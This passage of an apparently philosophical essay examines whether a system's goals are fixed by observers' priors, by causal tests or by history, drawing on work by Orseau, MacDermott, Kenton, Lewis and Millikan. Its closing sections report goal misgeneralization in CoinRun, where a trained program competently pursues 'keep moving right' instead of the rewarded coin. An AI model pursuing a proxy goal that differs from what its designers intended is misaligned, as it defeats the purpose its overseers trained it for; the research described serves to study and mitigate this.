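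This argument helps determine what a system's states are about, but it doesn't exclude the interpretation of a thermostat as an anti-rational system that hates 20 degrees, since that interpretation concerns the same room and boiler. Dennett excludes it by having the predictor start by assuming that the system is rational and has the desires it ought to have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so Dennett's method already contains the priors that their theorem requires.

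### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison of descriptions into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. A falling stone is better described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and a device description would take a huge list of numbers.

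To compare the two kinds of explanation, Orseau and colleagues give each a prior probability of one half. They then calculate how probable the observed actions are on average over all the devices they consider, M_d, and on average over all the agents, M_g. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Averaging automatically penalizes an explanation that could fit anything. A set of devices that includes one for nearly every possible behavior spreads its probability across all those behaviors, so it gives little to the behavior that occurs.

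They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves for each, which gives 4²⁴ deterministic devices, more than 100 trillion. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and takes a best step toward it, except when it makes a mistake, which happens at some unknown rate. The table shows −ln of the probability each explanation gives to the whole path, so lower values are better.

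| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, though 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds in favor of an agent are therefore about 940 to 1 for the direct path and nearly 100,000 to 1 for the roundabout one. An inefficient agent can still leave strong evidence of its goal if the goal is hard enough to reach.

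The calculation gives a 92 percent probability that a device produced the random path, but mainly because it allows only two explanations. Guessing every move with equal probability would give a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower (better) than the score of either explanation.

Other results depend on which goals the prior includes. When the triangle follows the walls, the calculation strongly favors a device. One might say that the triangle wants to avoid the walls, but that was not among the four possible goals. In another case, the triangle heads toward one balloon and then turns toward a different one. It scores 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a single fixed goal, and since lower is better, the calculation favors a device. If agents may occasionally change goals, the agent score falls to 30.30 and the calculation strongly favors an agent.

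Someone who thinks that goal ascription only needs priors can accept all of this. They can treat "agents sometimes change their minds" as another hypothesis, worth including because it fits the path much better. Orseau and colleagues themselves call the resulting probability subjective, because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

They also consider a much wider prior, which includes every device that a computer program can describe and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. Under this prior, the contrast between agents and devices mostly disappears. A device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so it can imitate any agent by adding only the fixed number of bits needed to write out the planner. The odds in favor of an agent therefore can't rise above a fixed limit, however long an observer watches.

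One remedy is to penalize programs that take a long time to run, as planning does. But if agents are not penalized for their planning time, the opposite problem arises: any device that can be rewritten as an agent will look better that way, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This seems sensible, but the reason for doing it is that the results would otherwise look wrong, so the prior partly encodes an existing opinion about which things are agents.

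### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how goal-directed systems are rather than classifying them as goal-directed or not. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, sees cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and moves left or right. The suggested utility function is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

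Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is the answer to a question about prediction. How much better can one predict the mouse by supposing that it is optimizing this utility function, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random? To avoid assuming anything else about the mouse, they consider each average utility that it could achieve and take the most random policy that achieves it. In this example, each of these policies moves toward the cheese with probability

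p = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)),

where β measures competence, as it does for a Boltzmann-rational agent. The score uses the β that predicts the mouse best:

score = (average of ln(probability given to the mouse's actual move)) − ln(1/2).

If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best choice is β = ln 2, which makes p equal 0.8. The average is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Subtracting ln(1/2) = −0.69 gives a score of 0.19. The table adds other policies.

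| The mouse's policy | Score for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always moves toward the cheese | 0.69 |
| Moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always moves left | 0 |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and missing the cheese every time is not accidental. They note that one could instead give a minus sign to any policy that does worse than chance, so that this mouse would score −0.69. Even then, someone has to decide whether a negative β means that the mouse dislikes cheese or that it loves cheese and always fails to get it. Both interpretations fit the mouse's behavior, so choosing the first is a prior.

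The measure has some desirable features. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system also scores 0 for anything it can't affect, so a mouse doesn't count as directed at making it rain.

The mouse that always moves left gets the cheese half the time, and no value of β predicts its moves better than a random guess, so it scores 0 on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. It would score 0.69 if utility could depend on the mouse's own moves, with 1 for left and −1 for right. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility may depend in any way on the system's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues let the experimenter exclude these actions from the variables on which utility may depend. This rules out the function U, which rewards a system for doing what its policy specifies. They mention that penalizing complicated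 utility functions can also exclude it, which is closer to the method of Orseau and colleagues.

Their solution requires someone to choose the variables. If the experimenter doesn't measure what the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low. Excluding the actions also achieves little when the remaining variables record them. For example, the mouse that always moves left would get the maximum score for a utility function that depends on its final position, even though that position is not an action. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and recommend treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

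Another drawback is that the experimenter must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of what the system did is not enough. The score also depends on the situations the system usually encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first step may reach different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

Several goals can also get high scores at once. In a gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from a single square to a group of squares in one corner. As the goal became easier to reach, the optimal policy's score for it fell. But when a program searched for the utility function with the best score, that score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those. They also prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through certain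 intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for those steps as for the outcome. The measure therefore can't show whether a mouse wants to reach the cheese's square for its own sake or because the cheese is there.

### Lewis on what Karl wants

In the measures so far, a prior helps identify a goal that a system may or may not have. The philosopher David Lewis gave priors a more important role. In 1974 he asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man named Karl, but nothing about his mind, could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with an earlier version by Donald Davidson, whose interpreter could use only Karl's behavior, while Lewis's may also look inside Karl's head.

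*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) first constrains interpretations with *principles of fit*. A state interpreted as Karl's intention to raise his hand should typically cause his hand to go up, and states interpreted as beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea should typically cause that intention. Lewis points out that a preposterous interpretation could satisfy all these principles, because one wrong assignment can make up for another. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards compensate for each other in the same way, but Lewis's interpreter already knows how Karl's inner states cause one another.

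Lewis adds principles of *charity* to exclude the preposterous interpretations. A charitable interpretation gives Karl the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived his life. It also favors *natural* properties, which mark real similarities between things. Being green is fairly natural, unlike being "grue", which means being green if someone examines the thing before a certain date and blue otherwise. These principles therefore favor the interpretation that Karl wants a long life over the perverse alternative that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If Karl knows that he was born on a Tuesday, the two desires give him the same reasons to act.

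For Lewis, Karl's desires just are the ones that the best interpretation assigns to him. Charity and naturalness are therefore part of what having a desire is, and Lewis did not offer charity as a good guess about what Karl probably wants. On this view, there is no further fact about what Karl wants that a charitable interpreter might miss.

This gives Lewis an answer to Abel and colleagues' argument that every criterion for goals is just part of an observer's frame. Hilary Putnam had argued similarly about language. If someone tries to fix what words refer to by stating an extra condition, the condition consists of more words, which need interpreting too, so Putnam concluded that no such condition could help. Lewis replied that nobody has to establish the condition by stating it. Our words do have fairly definite meanings, so something we did not stipulate must constrain them. In the same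 way, charity and naturalness could constrain what Karl wants even if no observer had thought of them.

The reply assumes that there is a fairly definite fact to explain. This is hard to deny about Karl but much easier to deny about a thermostat. Someone who denies it about a thermostat doesn't need whatever Lewis thinks makes the fact definite.

Some philosophers now apply this approach, *interpretationism*, to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing so explains its behavior well. They discuss models that invent a new name and use it to refer to something new. This is hard to explain if a model only passes on what people have written, but easy if it has intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal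 representations and stable dispositions to act, and reach only a tentative conclusion.

Chalmers observes that the task Lewis imagined is much closer to practical for AI systems than for Karl, because engineers can know nearly everything about the computations an AI system performs. He proposes programs that would log a system's goals and judgments, but warns that some of these might not be expressible in any human language. This is a problem for charity if a "reasonable" desire means one that people find reasonable. A system could then have a goal that is natural in Lewis's sense but that a charitable human interpreter would never consider.

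### When no more data can come

The comparison with physics faces a serious objection. In the example of the falling ball, one more measurement would exclude every formula except the one with the right value of c. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, and the rival pairs of planner and reward still remain. For any two hypotheses G and H, Bayes' rule says

P(G | data) / P(H | data) = P(G) / P(H) × P(data | G) / P(data | H).

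If G and H make different predictions, the last fraction usually comes to outweigh the prior odds as data accumulate, which is why Orseau and colleagues can say the bias in their widest prior soon vanishes. But if G and H imply the same policy, the last fraction is always 1, so two observers will never come to agree if one starts out nearly sure that a person likes cake and the other favors the hypothesis that the person is an anti-rational cake hater.

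One reply is that science also has rival hypotheses that no data can separate. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Every observation fits this hypothesis, yet people reject it without concluding that the past depends on historians. This shows that something can be a fact even if no evidence could establish it. But Isaac Newton believed that every body has an absolute velocity through space, though by his own laws no experiment could detect it, and physicists eventually concluded that there was no such velocity. The comparison with science therefore leaves open whether a person's real reward is a fact that evidence can't establish, like the distant past, or doesn't exist, like absolute velocity.

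A better reply is that there is evidence beyond a whole policy. The person who likes cake and the anti-rational cake hater might have brains that work differently, just as a thermostat set to 22 degrees with a faulty sensor differs inside from an accurate one set to 20. More data about goals could then become available, as it can about electrons. But the observer would need to know which features of a brain make something a reward and which make it part of a planner. Lewis's preposterous interpretations also fit the causal roles of the inner states, so looking inside does not remove the need for priors.

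Lewis's own reply is that when two interpretations fit everything, charity makes one of them correct. It would then be a mistake to give odds of 1,000 to 1 that Karl wants a long life rather than the perverse alternative, because there would be no chance of error. This answers the objection but gives up the comparison with physics. Simplicity is not part of what it is to be an electron. A physicist who prefers the simplest formula could be wrong about the ball, but a perfectly charitable interpreter who knew all the physical facts could not be wrong about Karl.

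It is also unclear where a good prior over goals would come from. Physicists have some reason to trust simple formulas, because simple formulas that fitted early measurements have often predicted later ones. A prior over goals can build up a similar record of predicting behavior, but a rival prior that favors different goals and implies the same policy would have the same record. To check whether a prior picks out true goals, someone would have to know some true goals in another way. People can start from their own wants when judging what other people want, but those wants are a steadily worse guide to the goals of mice, bacteria and computer programs.

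The view that goal ascription only needs priors is therefore right about the many cases in which rival goals would lead to different behavior somewhere. A thermostat's log from one winter, like ten measurements of a falling ball, fits several hypotheses that further observations could separate. When rival goals share a whole policy, a prior can still favor one of them, but no observed behavior can ever correct that choice.

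### Simplicity and language

Most of the priors in this debate favor simplicity, and how simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" seems simpler than "keep it at 20 until the year 2050 and at 25 from then on". But a language could have one word for "20 until 2050 and 25 from then on" and another for "25 until 2050 and 20 from then on". Its speakers could state the second goal with one word, but would need both words and the date to state the first. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" to make this point about scientific predictions. So if observers choose the language, they also seem to be choosing which goal to ascribe.

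A partial answer is that the choice of language matters only when the competing descriptions are close in length, because switching languages can't add more to a description than the length of a translator. If supposing that an animal wants food shortens the description of its behavior by 1,000 bits, and the translator takes 100, then speakers of both languages will ascribe the same goal. They might disagree about the thermostat, which is close to the borderline. In the grid, the triangle's running in circles favored the device explanation by about 28 bits. A different language could reverse that result, though the margin would grow if the triangle kept circling.

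This answer does not help with rivals that share a policy, because the difference between them never grows. It also overstates how well simplicity excludes the utility function that copies a policy. Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps to the magenta balloon. A goal that lists all 20 moves takes 40 bits, while naming one of four balloons takes only 2. This wide margin exists only in a language that can't describe the planner. In a general programming language, the copying goal is only slightly longer than the planner and its real goal together, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair.

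Lewis answers that some languages are better than others for measuring simplicity. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he measures simplicity only in a language whose basic vocabulary refers to perfectly natural properties. He needed this rule for the laws of nature too, since otherwise one could write any theory as a single short axiom by inventing a suitable word. If Lewis is right, an agent's goals depend on the observer no more than the laws of physics do.

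According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some philosophers reject the idea of natural properties altogether because they think it mistakenly projects human concerns and purposes onto the world. Lewis has limited means of persuading them because, as *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* notes, he took the distinction between natural and other properties as more or less primitive.

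Naturalness raises a separate difficulty for goals, because it might favor the view that a mouse wants contact with one of the molecules that make cheese smell, rather than cheese. Perfectly natural properties are the kind that fundamental physics describes, and in those terms a definition of the molecule would be much shorter than a definition of cheese, which would be enormously long. This could be true of some mice, but it would be strange if physics settled the question without any facts about mice. Lewis says that naturalness comes in degrees and that an interpreter must balance it against other considerations, but he gives no formula for doing so.

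One could instead take the vocabulary from the system itself. A mouse has receptors for certain smells and nerve cells that respond to certain places. Goals that are simple to state in terms of what its brain can detect are better candidates than goals that are simple to state in English or in the language of physics. The observer would then no longer choose the language, but this approach requires facts about how the mouse works and how it came to work that way.

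## The view that causes and history fix a system's goals

The argument for observer-relativity depends on the premise that nothing about a system makes one goal more its own than another, apart from how well each goal fits its behavior. Realists about goals reject this premise. They can accept every theorem about triviality and underdetermination, because those theorems concern which goals fit a policy, and realists think a system's goals depend on more than its policy. In their view, a system has a goal if it behaves as it does *because* of what the behavior brings about. For some realists, whether this is so depends on what the system would do if its actions had different effects, and for others it depends on how the system came to exist.

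### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes the causal approach and defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it as well as any plug could, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think a method like that of Orseau and colleagues, which compares descriptions only of what a system actually does, could mistake the rock for an agent.

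In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore chooses right, but so does a mouse that always goes right. An experimenter can tell them apart by putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time and repeating the trial until the mouse has had a chance to learn this. Only the mouse that wants cheese will change its choice. It would also change its choice if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way.

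The mouse might care about where it stands, or only about the cheese. The experimenter can test this by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' score could not distinguish these two goals. The test also requires the mouse to stop adjusting when its choices no longer affect anything. A weathervane fails this requirement because it turns with the wind whether or not its turning makes any difference.

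### The thermostat and its makers

A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater doesn't change its policy, so it fails the test just as the rock does, and Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have reversed the switching rule, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. The same applies to most programs that learn by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished program no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

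Including the designers also helps decide between the thermostat's rival goals. Suppose a candle holds the sensor at 25 degrees whatever happens in the room, and the designers know this. If they want a warm room, they will still care whether the appliance heats or cools, and they might switch it with a timer instead of the sensor. If they want only a certain reading on the sensor, no switching rule can change that reading, so they have no reason to adopt a new one.

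The test rules out many goals that the utility construction allows. Suppose a lamp lights whenever Alex, the creature that twitches sporadically on the ground, makes the exact movement its policy specifies. If someone rewires the lamp to light at any other movement instead, Alex still twitches as before, so it wasn't twitching to light the lamp.

Experiments can exclude goals like lighting the lamp, but they can't test the reply that Alex's goal is simply to match its policy, whatever the lamp does. A twitch matches the policy by definition, so nobody can intervene to change whether it does. Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to leave out variables that are logically tied to one another in this way, which excludes the goal of matching the policy.

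Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. One assumption is that agents always respond to a change by choosing the best available policy, which amounts to knowing the planner. Without this assumption, the test can show that cheese matters to a mouse, but not whether the mouse likes cheese or hates it and always fails to avoid it.

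### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues admit that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. The table shows the procedure's results for three models of this process.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
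|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

This dependence is fairly harmless. The last model mistakes a means for an end, but adding the missing variable corrects the mistake.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one common design for learning programs, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The procedure finds two agents, a critic that aims at accurate predictions and an actor that aims at a high score from the critic. In a coarser model of the same program, it finds only one agent, which tries to influence the reward.

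MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, raise a more serious problem. The test counts a system as an agent if its policy changes when the workings of the environment change, so a modeler has to decide what belongs to those workings. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. A modeler can treat the cheese's location in two ways without changing the causal structure. If the location is part of the environment's workings, the mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, so the test counts it as an agent. If the location is just something the mouse observes, the mouse always follows the same policy, "go toward the cheese", and the test finds no agent.

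A slightly better thermostat raises the same difficulty. Suppose it detects that the room is cooling while the circuit is closed, and then reverses its switching rule. It can now work with the cooler, so it seems to pass the test. But one could also say it follows a single, more complicated rule that never changes. The modeler decides whether to call the reversal a change of policy, but under either description this thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees with either appliance, and the ordinary one can't.

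*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* groups Kenton and colleagues with others who model agents from the outside, and objects that predicting behavior differs from finding the mechanisms that cause it. The objection is only partly fair to Kenton and colleagues, because their experiments do establish causes. But the experiments show which changes a policy responds to, not how the system produces the response.

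### Why hearts exist

If a thermostat owes its goal to its makers, its history may matter more than anything it would do now. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise at every beat, so we can't tell from its behavior which effect is its purpose. But animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the noise played no part in this. Wright's proposal also covers artifacts, which exist because someone chose them for what they do. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, much of the later literature in effect refines Wright's idea, although several of its contributors resist this description.

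The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends a more detailed account. Roughly, a thing has the *proper function* F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F. A thing can also inherit a function from its producer, if the producer has the function of bringing about F and normally does so by making things of that kind. So a new invention can have a purpose even though it isn't a copy of anything earlier.

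Because a proper function depends on history, a thing can have a function it is unable to perform. A can opener that won't open any can is still for opening cans. If a thermostat sticks and the room settles at 35 degrees, the thermostat is still for keeping the room at 20. Accounts based on stability had trouble explaining this. Clouds produce rain but have no purpose. Wright's simpler formula doesn't clearly exclude them, since rain helps fill the seas from which new clouds form. Millikan's account excludes them more easily, because new clouds aren't copies of old ones.

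History can even determine which goal a system has when its behavior and inner workings don't. Two physically identical thermostats might both store the number 22 and have sensors that read two degrees high, so that both keep a room at 20 degrees. The first one's makers wanted 22 degrees and didn't know the sensors were faulty. The second one's makers wanted 20, knew about the fault and stored 22 to compensate. If the makers' intentions give the thermostats their purposes, the first is failing at its purpose and the second is succeeding.

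The historical account also rules out the claim that thermostats aim to avoid 20 degrees and always fail. A proper function of the basic kind must be something a thing's ancestors did, and no factory copied earlier thermostats because they kept rooms away from 20 degrees. The account rules out the goal of matching the thermostat's policy for a similar reason. If thermostats with the same policy had controlled coolers, they would have made cold rooms colder, and nobody would have wanted more of them.

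This account also offers a way to end the regress in which each observer's purposes depend on another observer. A thermostat gets its purpose from the purposes of its manufacturer, and Millikan explains people's purposes by the history of the organs and behaviors that produce them. That history includes natural selection that took place before there were any observers.

### The accidental duplicate

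Suppose scattered molecules happen to form an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate is not a copy in Millikan's sense, because the original had no part in causing it. She accepts that its heart is therefore not for pumping blood, and that when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. Many philosophers think this shows that her definition is wrong.

Millikan replies that the duplicate is like fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means can mistake fool's gold for it, because it has the marks by which they recognize gold. She treats negative feedback, which the 1943 paper emphasized, as a mark of purpose, just as red litmus paper is a mark of acid. She argues that in the real world, everything that has shown such marks in a complex form has had the right history. Her definition is meant to explain what lies behind the marks, as "the element with atomic number 79"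 does for gold, and not to match what people would say about every imaginary case. For the same reason, she isn't troubled that William Harvey discovered what the heart does without knowing about natural selection.

This defense is reasonable for hearts but harder to accept for goals. If the duplicate heads for the kitchen and finds the door locked, it will look for another way in. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' test as easily as the original person, and anyone trying to keep it from the food would be foolish to assume it had no goal. An ordinary thermostat is the opposite case, because it has the right history but doesn't adapt.

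Millikan thinks purpose is a single phenomenon, unlike jade, which she notes turned out to be two different minerals. But "having a goal" may be more like jade. People may use the phrase both for adapting to the effects of one's actions and for having a history of selection, without noticing the difference because both are usually true of animals.

### One history, several descriptions

A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in its ancestors' ponds most of these were flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a critic of historical accounts, argued that natural selection can't settle whether the snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things. If the two descriptions picked out the same things in the past, the frogs that caught one also caught the other, and either description fits their past success.

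A defender of the historical account can ask what would have happened if the small dark moving things that frogs ate had not been flies. If they had been lead pellets, the frogs would have starved, which counts against "small dark moving things" as the frog's goal. This doesn't support "flies", since any other edible insect would have fed the frogs as well, so "food" is a better answer than either. But this defense relies on claims about what would have happened in the past, which nobody can go back to test.

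Even then, snapping catches food, which keeps the frog alive, which allows it to breed, and selection favored snapping for all of these effects. A thermostat has a similar chain of effects, from a warm room to comfortable residents to satisfied customers. History excludes effects outside such a chain, such as the heart's noise or the click of the thermostat's switch, but it doesn't single out one effect within the chain as the goal.

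A thing's history can also give it conflicting purposes. Suppose the factory intends its thermostats to keep rooms at 22 degrees, but a fault makes them keep rooms at 20, and they sell for years because customers happen to like 20. Later thermostats seem to have the purpose of keeping rooms at 20, because they exist only because earlier ones did that, and also the purpose of keeping rooms at 22, because the factory still makes them for that.

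The reason a desire exists can also differ from what the desire is for. People probably enjoy sweet things because sugar nourished their ancestors, but someone who buys a diet drink wants the taste without the sugar. Millikan argues that the functions of explicit intentions do match what people intend. Her argument requires a theory of how minds represent things, in addition to the claim that purposes come from selection.

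### Measuring whether a system adapts

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also want to locate agency in the system itself. They object that Abel and colleagues' frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This doesn't follow, since velocity depends on a frame of reference and is still objective. But it is fair to ask that a theory of agency identify what in the system is being measured relative to the frame.

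Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that agents must meet, though meeting it isn't enough to make something an agent. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system responds to its present input and remembers nothing. A Class II system has a memory, but the rule by which it transforms its input stays fixed. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system does:

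Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

Here Iₜ is the input at time t, Rₜ the output, Tₜ the current rule, εₜ random noise, and G the way each output changes the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents.

Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with three simulated devices: a simple switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier), and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each device a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and fitted straight lines to its inputs and outputs in overlapping four-second windows. The slope of each line shows how strongly the device responds. The slope settled to a constant for the ordinary memristor, but rose clearly for the adaptive one as the wave sped up. In another test, the delay between input and output stayed constant for the ordinary memristor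 and slowly grew for the adaptive one.

These tests measure changes in how a system responds to its input, not whether it has a goal, and Kagan and colleagues deliberately distinguish adaptivity from learning to achieve a goal. A microphone that turns itself down after a loud noise could meet the condition. So the condition might exclude some systems that have goals only in the trivial sense, but it can't help us choose among the goals we could ascribe to a system that passes.

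The view that causes and history fix a system's goals also relies on an observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both names describe a device that switches between on and off. Their simulated thermostat runs on a timer and ignores its input, whereas a useful thermostat has to respond to its input.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what counts as the rule. Kagan and colleagues treat a change in an ordinary memristor's resistance as a new state under the same rule, but they treat a change in the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as a new rule. One could instead count the sensitivity as part of the state. The two equations would then form a single fixed rule, and the device would belong to Class II. The slope would still rise, but this would no longer make the device a candidate for agency.

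### Which rivals remain

The table shows how the two realist accounts treat some rivals to the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. In the causal column, the thermostat and its makers count as one system.

| Rival goal | Causal test | Historical account |
|---|---|---|
| Match the thermostat's policy | Excluded by a rule about variables | Excluded |
| Keep the sensor at 20 degrees | Excluded if the makers would adapt despite the candle | Excluded if buyers wanted warm rooms |
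| Avoid 20 degrees and always fail | Remains | Excluded |
| Keep the residents comfortable | Testable if the model includes comfort | Remains |

Both accounts give good reason to reject the premise that only fit distinguishes one goal from another. No choice of variables will make Alex respond to the lamp, and no description of the past will make a heart's noise the reason animals have hearts. But neither account gives every system exactly one goal. The causal test leaves open which variables to include and what counts as a change of policy, while the historical account leaves open which of several helpful effects is the goal.

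An observer who traces the thermostat's goal to its makers must also find out what the makers want, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the makers' behavior too. If the observer appeals to the makers' history instead, they find another chain of effects, from food to survival to offspring, and again have to decide which effect to call the goal.

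## Evidence that can separate rival goal ascriptions

How well evidence can separate rival goal ascriptions depends on how far they agree about the system's behavior. Some rivals disagree about what the system has already done. For example, a thermostat with an accurate sensor that aimed at 25 degrees would not have kept the room around 20 all winter. Other rivals agree about the past but disagree about what the system would do in a situation that hasn't come up. Still others agree about what it would do in every situation it could meet, such as "it aims at 20" and "it aims at 22 but its sensor reads two degrees high".

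These relations hold between goal-planner pairs. For example, the candle under the sensor separates "keep the room at 20" from "keep the sensor at 20" only if the thermostat has information about the candle.

All the views allow an observer to reject an ascription that conflicts with the record, but they differ about attempts to rescue it. For example, someone could insist that the thermostat aims at 25 degrees but has a sensor that reads five degrees high. People who think purpose depends on the observer can treat this as another permissible frame. People who rely on priors would call the rescue possible but improbable, because it requires an unusual fault. Realists, who think causes or history fix a system's goals, would check the sensor.

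Rival goal ascriptions can fit the same past behavior but predict different future behavior. In such cases, proponents of the priors view expect new observations to outweigh the observer's initial beliefs. Realists who favor causal tests expect experiments to reveal which effects the behavior depends on. Defenders of observer-relativity correctly expect that some other goal will also fit the new behavior, but this is no evidence for their view because it would be true whatever happened.

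### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. The goals "get the coin", "keep moving right" and "reach the wall" all fit what the program learned to do.

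The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It hit the coin somewhat more often than a program that couldn't see the coin would have, so "keep moving right" isn't a perfect description either. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a program keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

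Moving the coin didn't separate "keep moving right" from "reach the wall", so a further test used levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The character reached this wall 114 times and kept running through it every time, which favors "keep moving right". Looking inside the program would have suggested "reach the wall" instead. Its critic, the part that predicts reward, gave the highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that evaluates situations therefore seemed to have different goals.

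The program went for the coin far more often when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for a program to learn to find them anywhere. So the training process responded to where the coins were, but the finished program did not, as Kenton and colleagues would expect of a simple agent. A historical account like Millikan's might imply that the program is *for* getting coins, since it took its present form because earlier versions got them. The program would then be failing at its purpose while very competently pursuing another goal.

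When a program's rewards fit several goals, the way it learns can also determine which goal it adopts. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a program that first trained with the coin at the end of the level. It then kept learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved, and it learned to go for the coin. Its rewards had never distinguished the coin from the end of the level, so the method of learning must have supplied the preference, much as a prior does for an observer.

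### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers looked for the disagreements more systematically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) chooses training levels adversarially, favoring those where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score. A program that runs past the coin does badly on levels where the coin is not at the end, so it encounters more of them in training, and the method reduced goal misgeneralization.

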